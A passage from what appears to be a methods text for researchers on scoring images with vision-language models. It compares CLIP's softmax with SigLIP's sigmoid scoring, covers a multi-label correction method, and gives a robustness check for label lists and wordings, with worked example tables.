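The methods so far change what happens after the model has produced its cosines. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, changed the training itself, and named the resulting models SigLIP. For a batch of *N* images and their *N* texts, the training penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\, v_i\cdot u_j + b)\big),$$

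where *vᵢ* is an image vector, *uⱼ* is a text vector, and *zᵢⱼ* is 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they don't. The scale factor *t* and the bias *b* are single numbers that the model learns. Each term contains one image and one text, so the model answers a separate yes-or-no question for every pair, and no text competes with another for a share of a fixed total.

The bias is included because almost all image-text pairs don't match. In a batch of 32,768, each image has one matching text and 32,767 others. Zhai and colleagues start *t* at 10 and *b* at −10, so a pair with a cosine of zero begins with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is close to the true frequency. Without the bias, it would begin at one half, and the first training steps would mostly correct that error.

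After training, σ(*ts* + *b*) gives a probability for one image and one text. The example below uses invented cosines, with *t* = 100 and *b* = −13. The last column shows the softmax shares after "puppy" is added to the list.

| Query | Cosine | Logit with bias | Sigmoid | Softmax share | Softmax share with "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| "person" | 0.14 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
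| "car" | 0.05 | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
| "puppy" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.88 | | 0.42 |

The sigmoid scores for "dog" and "person" are both high, and adding "puppy" to the list doesn't change them. If no query fits a picture, all the scores can be low, which is impossible with a softmax.

Training with a sigmoid doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Zhai and colleagues compared it with softmax training on the same data and found that the sigmoid did clearly better with batch sizes below about 16,000 and about equally well with larger ones.

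Like CLIP, the sigmoid model is trained to predict whether a text came with an image, so its score is not the probability that the text is true of the picture. If *r* is the text's density ratio for that image, the correct odds in a batch of *N* pairs are *r*/(*N* − 1). In the earlier example, "a photo of a dog" had a density ratio of 100, so its odds in a batch of 32,768 would be about 0.003, even if the picture plainly shows a dog. A perfect model would therefore give low scores to short, common descriptions and high scores to detailed ones that fit few other pictures. A cut-off of 0.5 has no special meaning for a researcher's own queries, so the researcher needs labelled pictures to find the best one.

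Mantini and Shah write that SigLIP users typically compute class probabilities with a softmax over all the candidate classes, to stay consistent with the classification task. This removes the benefit of scoring each query separately. SigLIP's bias is the same for every query, so it cancels in the softmax, and the shares depend on the list exactly as CLIP's do. Researchers who choose SigLIP for its separate scores should check which function their software applies.

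Replacing CLIP's softmax with a sigmoid doesn't work without an added bias. In the first example, the logits of "human", "text" and "fruit" were 20, 19 and 18, and the sigmoid maps all three to values above 0.99999998.

### Pictures with several labels

*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* gives this saturation as one reason for keeping the softmax even when a picture can have several labels. The other is that CLIP learned with a softmax. The method then tries to undo some of the competition between labels, in three steps:

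1. It finds the label with the highest share. If that share is above 0.5, the label becomes the anchor.
2. For every other label, it estimates from the earlier pictures how much more common the label is when the anchor is present.
3. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to the label's logit.

Suppose the anchor is "knife". If "fork" has an average share of 0.02 over all earlier pictures but 0.10 in those with a knife, its logit rises by log 5, or about 1.6. The logits of labels that seldom appear with knives fall.

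The researchers measured performance with mean average precision. For each label, this ranks the pictures by their score and rewards rankings that put the pictures with that label first. Over five test sets, the correction raised the average from 62.6 to 71.8 for CLIP ViT-B/16. They also divided the pictures by how many labels each one has:

| Labels in the picture | CLIP | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
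| 1 or 2 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| 3 or 4 | 55.4 | 66.3 |
| 5 to 7 | 49.9 | 61.7 |
| 8 or more | 41.1 | 51.6 |

The correction raised performance by 10 to 12 points in every group, but performance still fell by about 22 points from the first row to the last, as it did without the correction. Competition for the softmax total may explain part of the fall. Pictures with many labels are also likely to contain smaller and partly hidden objects, which would make any method less accurate.

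A wrong anchor can make the other scores worse. On the VOC2007 test set, the correction reduced precision from 24.9 to 21.2 on the pictures with a wrong anchor. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of low-resolution photographs, 41 per cent of the confident anchors were wrong, but the correction still improved the overall result.

The method has a further drawback for measurement, because the score of "fork" now depends on the list, the pictures that came before, and whether the model detected a knife. Processing the pictures in five different orders hardly changed the overall precision, so the order seems to be a minor concern. But a researcher who used these scores to study which objects appear together would partly be measuring the correction, which raises the score of "fork" when the model detects a knife.

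### A check on the list and the wording

Whichever method they choose, researchers can measure how much their results depend on the list and the wording if they save the image vectors and the unrounded cosines. Encoding the images takes most of the computing time, but they only have to do it once. To test a new phrase, they encode one short text and multiply its vector by the saved image vectors.

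The check has three parts:

- **Drop each query in turn.** Recalculate the remaining shares and compare the order of the images before and after.
- **Add distractors.** These should include things that really appear in the pictures, which a captioning program can help to find, as it did for Lu and colleagues. Phrases about style, such as "a blurry photo", are also worth trying.
- **Paraphrase each query.** Use several wordings that a colleague would accept as equivalent, and change one query at a time before changing them all.

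The invented example below shows the first part for five pictures and the query "sad". The last three columns are its softmax shares.

| Picture | "Sad" cosine | "Happy" cosine | "Dog" cosine | Full list | Without "dog" | Without "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.220 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
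| 4 | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical and −1 for reversed. When pictures are ranked by their "sad" scores, the correlation with the full list's ranking is 0.9 if "happy" is removed, but only 0.5 if "dog" is removed. The ranking therefore depends heavily on including "dog", and a paper that used these scores should report that. If the study averages the scores for each person, the correlation should compare rankings of people instead of pictures, since averaging can hide a change or increase its effect.

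The same steps apply to the other methods with small changes. Dropping a query doesn't change raw cosines, so only the paraphrases matter. For rescaled scores, researchers should also recalculate the constants on different subsets of the images. For opposite pairs, they should replace the opposite, and for reference phrases, they should replace the references.

Regression coefficients need more care, because dropping a query both changes the shares of the other queries and removes a predictor from the model. To separate these effects, a researcher can drop "dog" as a predictor and fit the model twice, once with the original shares of the remaining queries and once with the recalculated shares. Any difference between these two fits comes from the softmax. The change from the original model to the first fit would occur with any set of correlated predictors.

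There is no established limit on how much a coefficient can acceptably move when the lists and wordings change, but its standard error gives a sense of scale. Suppose the coefficient of "sad" is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10. If it stays between 0.35 and 0.46 across all the lists and wordings, the choice of phrases adds little to the sampling uncertainty. If it ranges from −0.05 to 0.52, the choice of phrases adds more uncertainty than sampling does, and the paper should report the whole range next to the coefficient.
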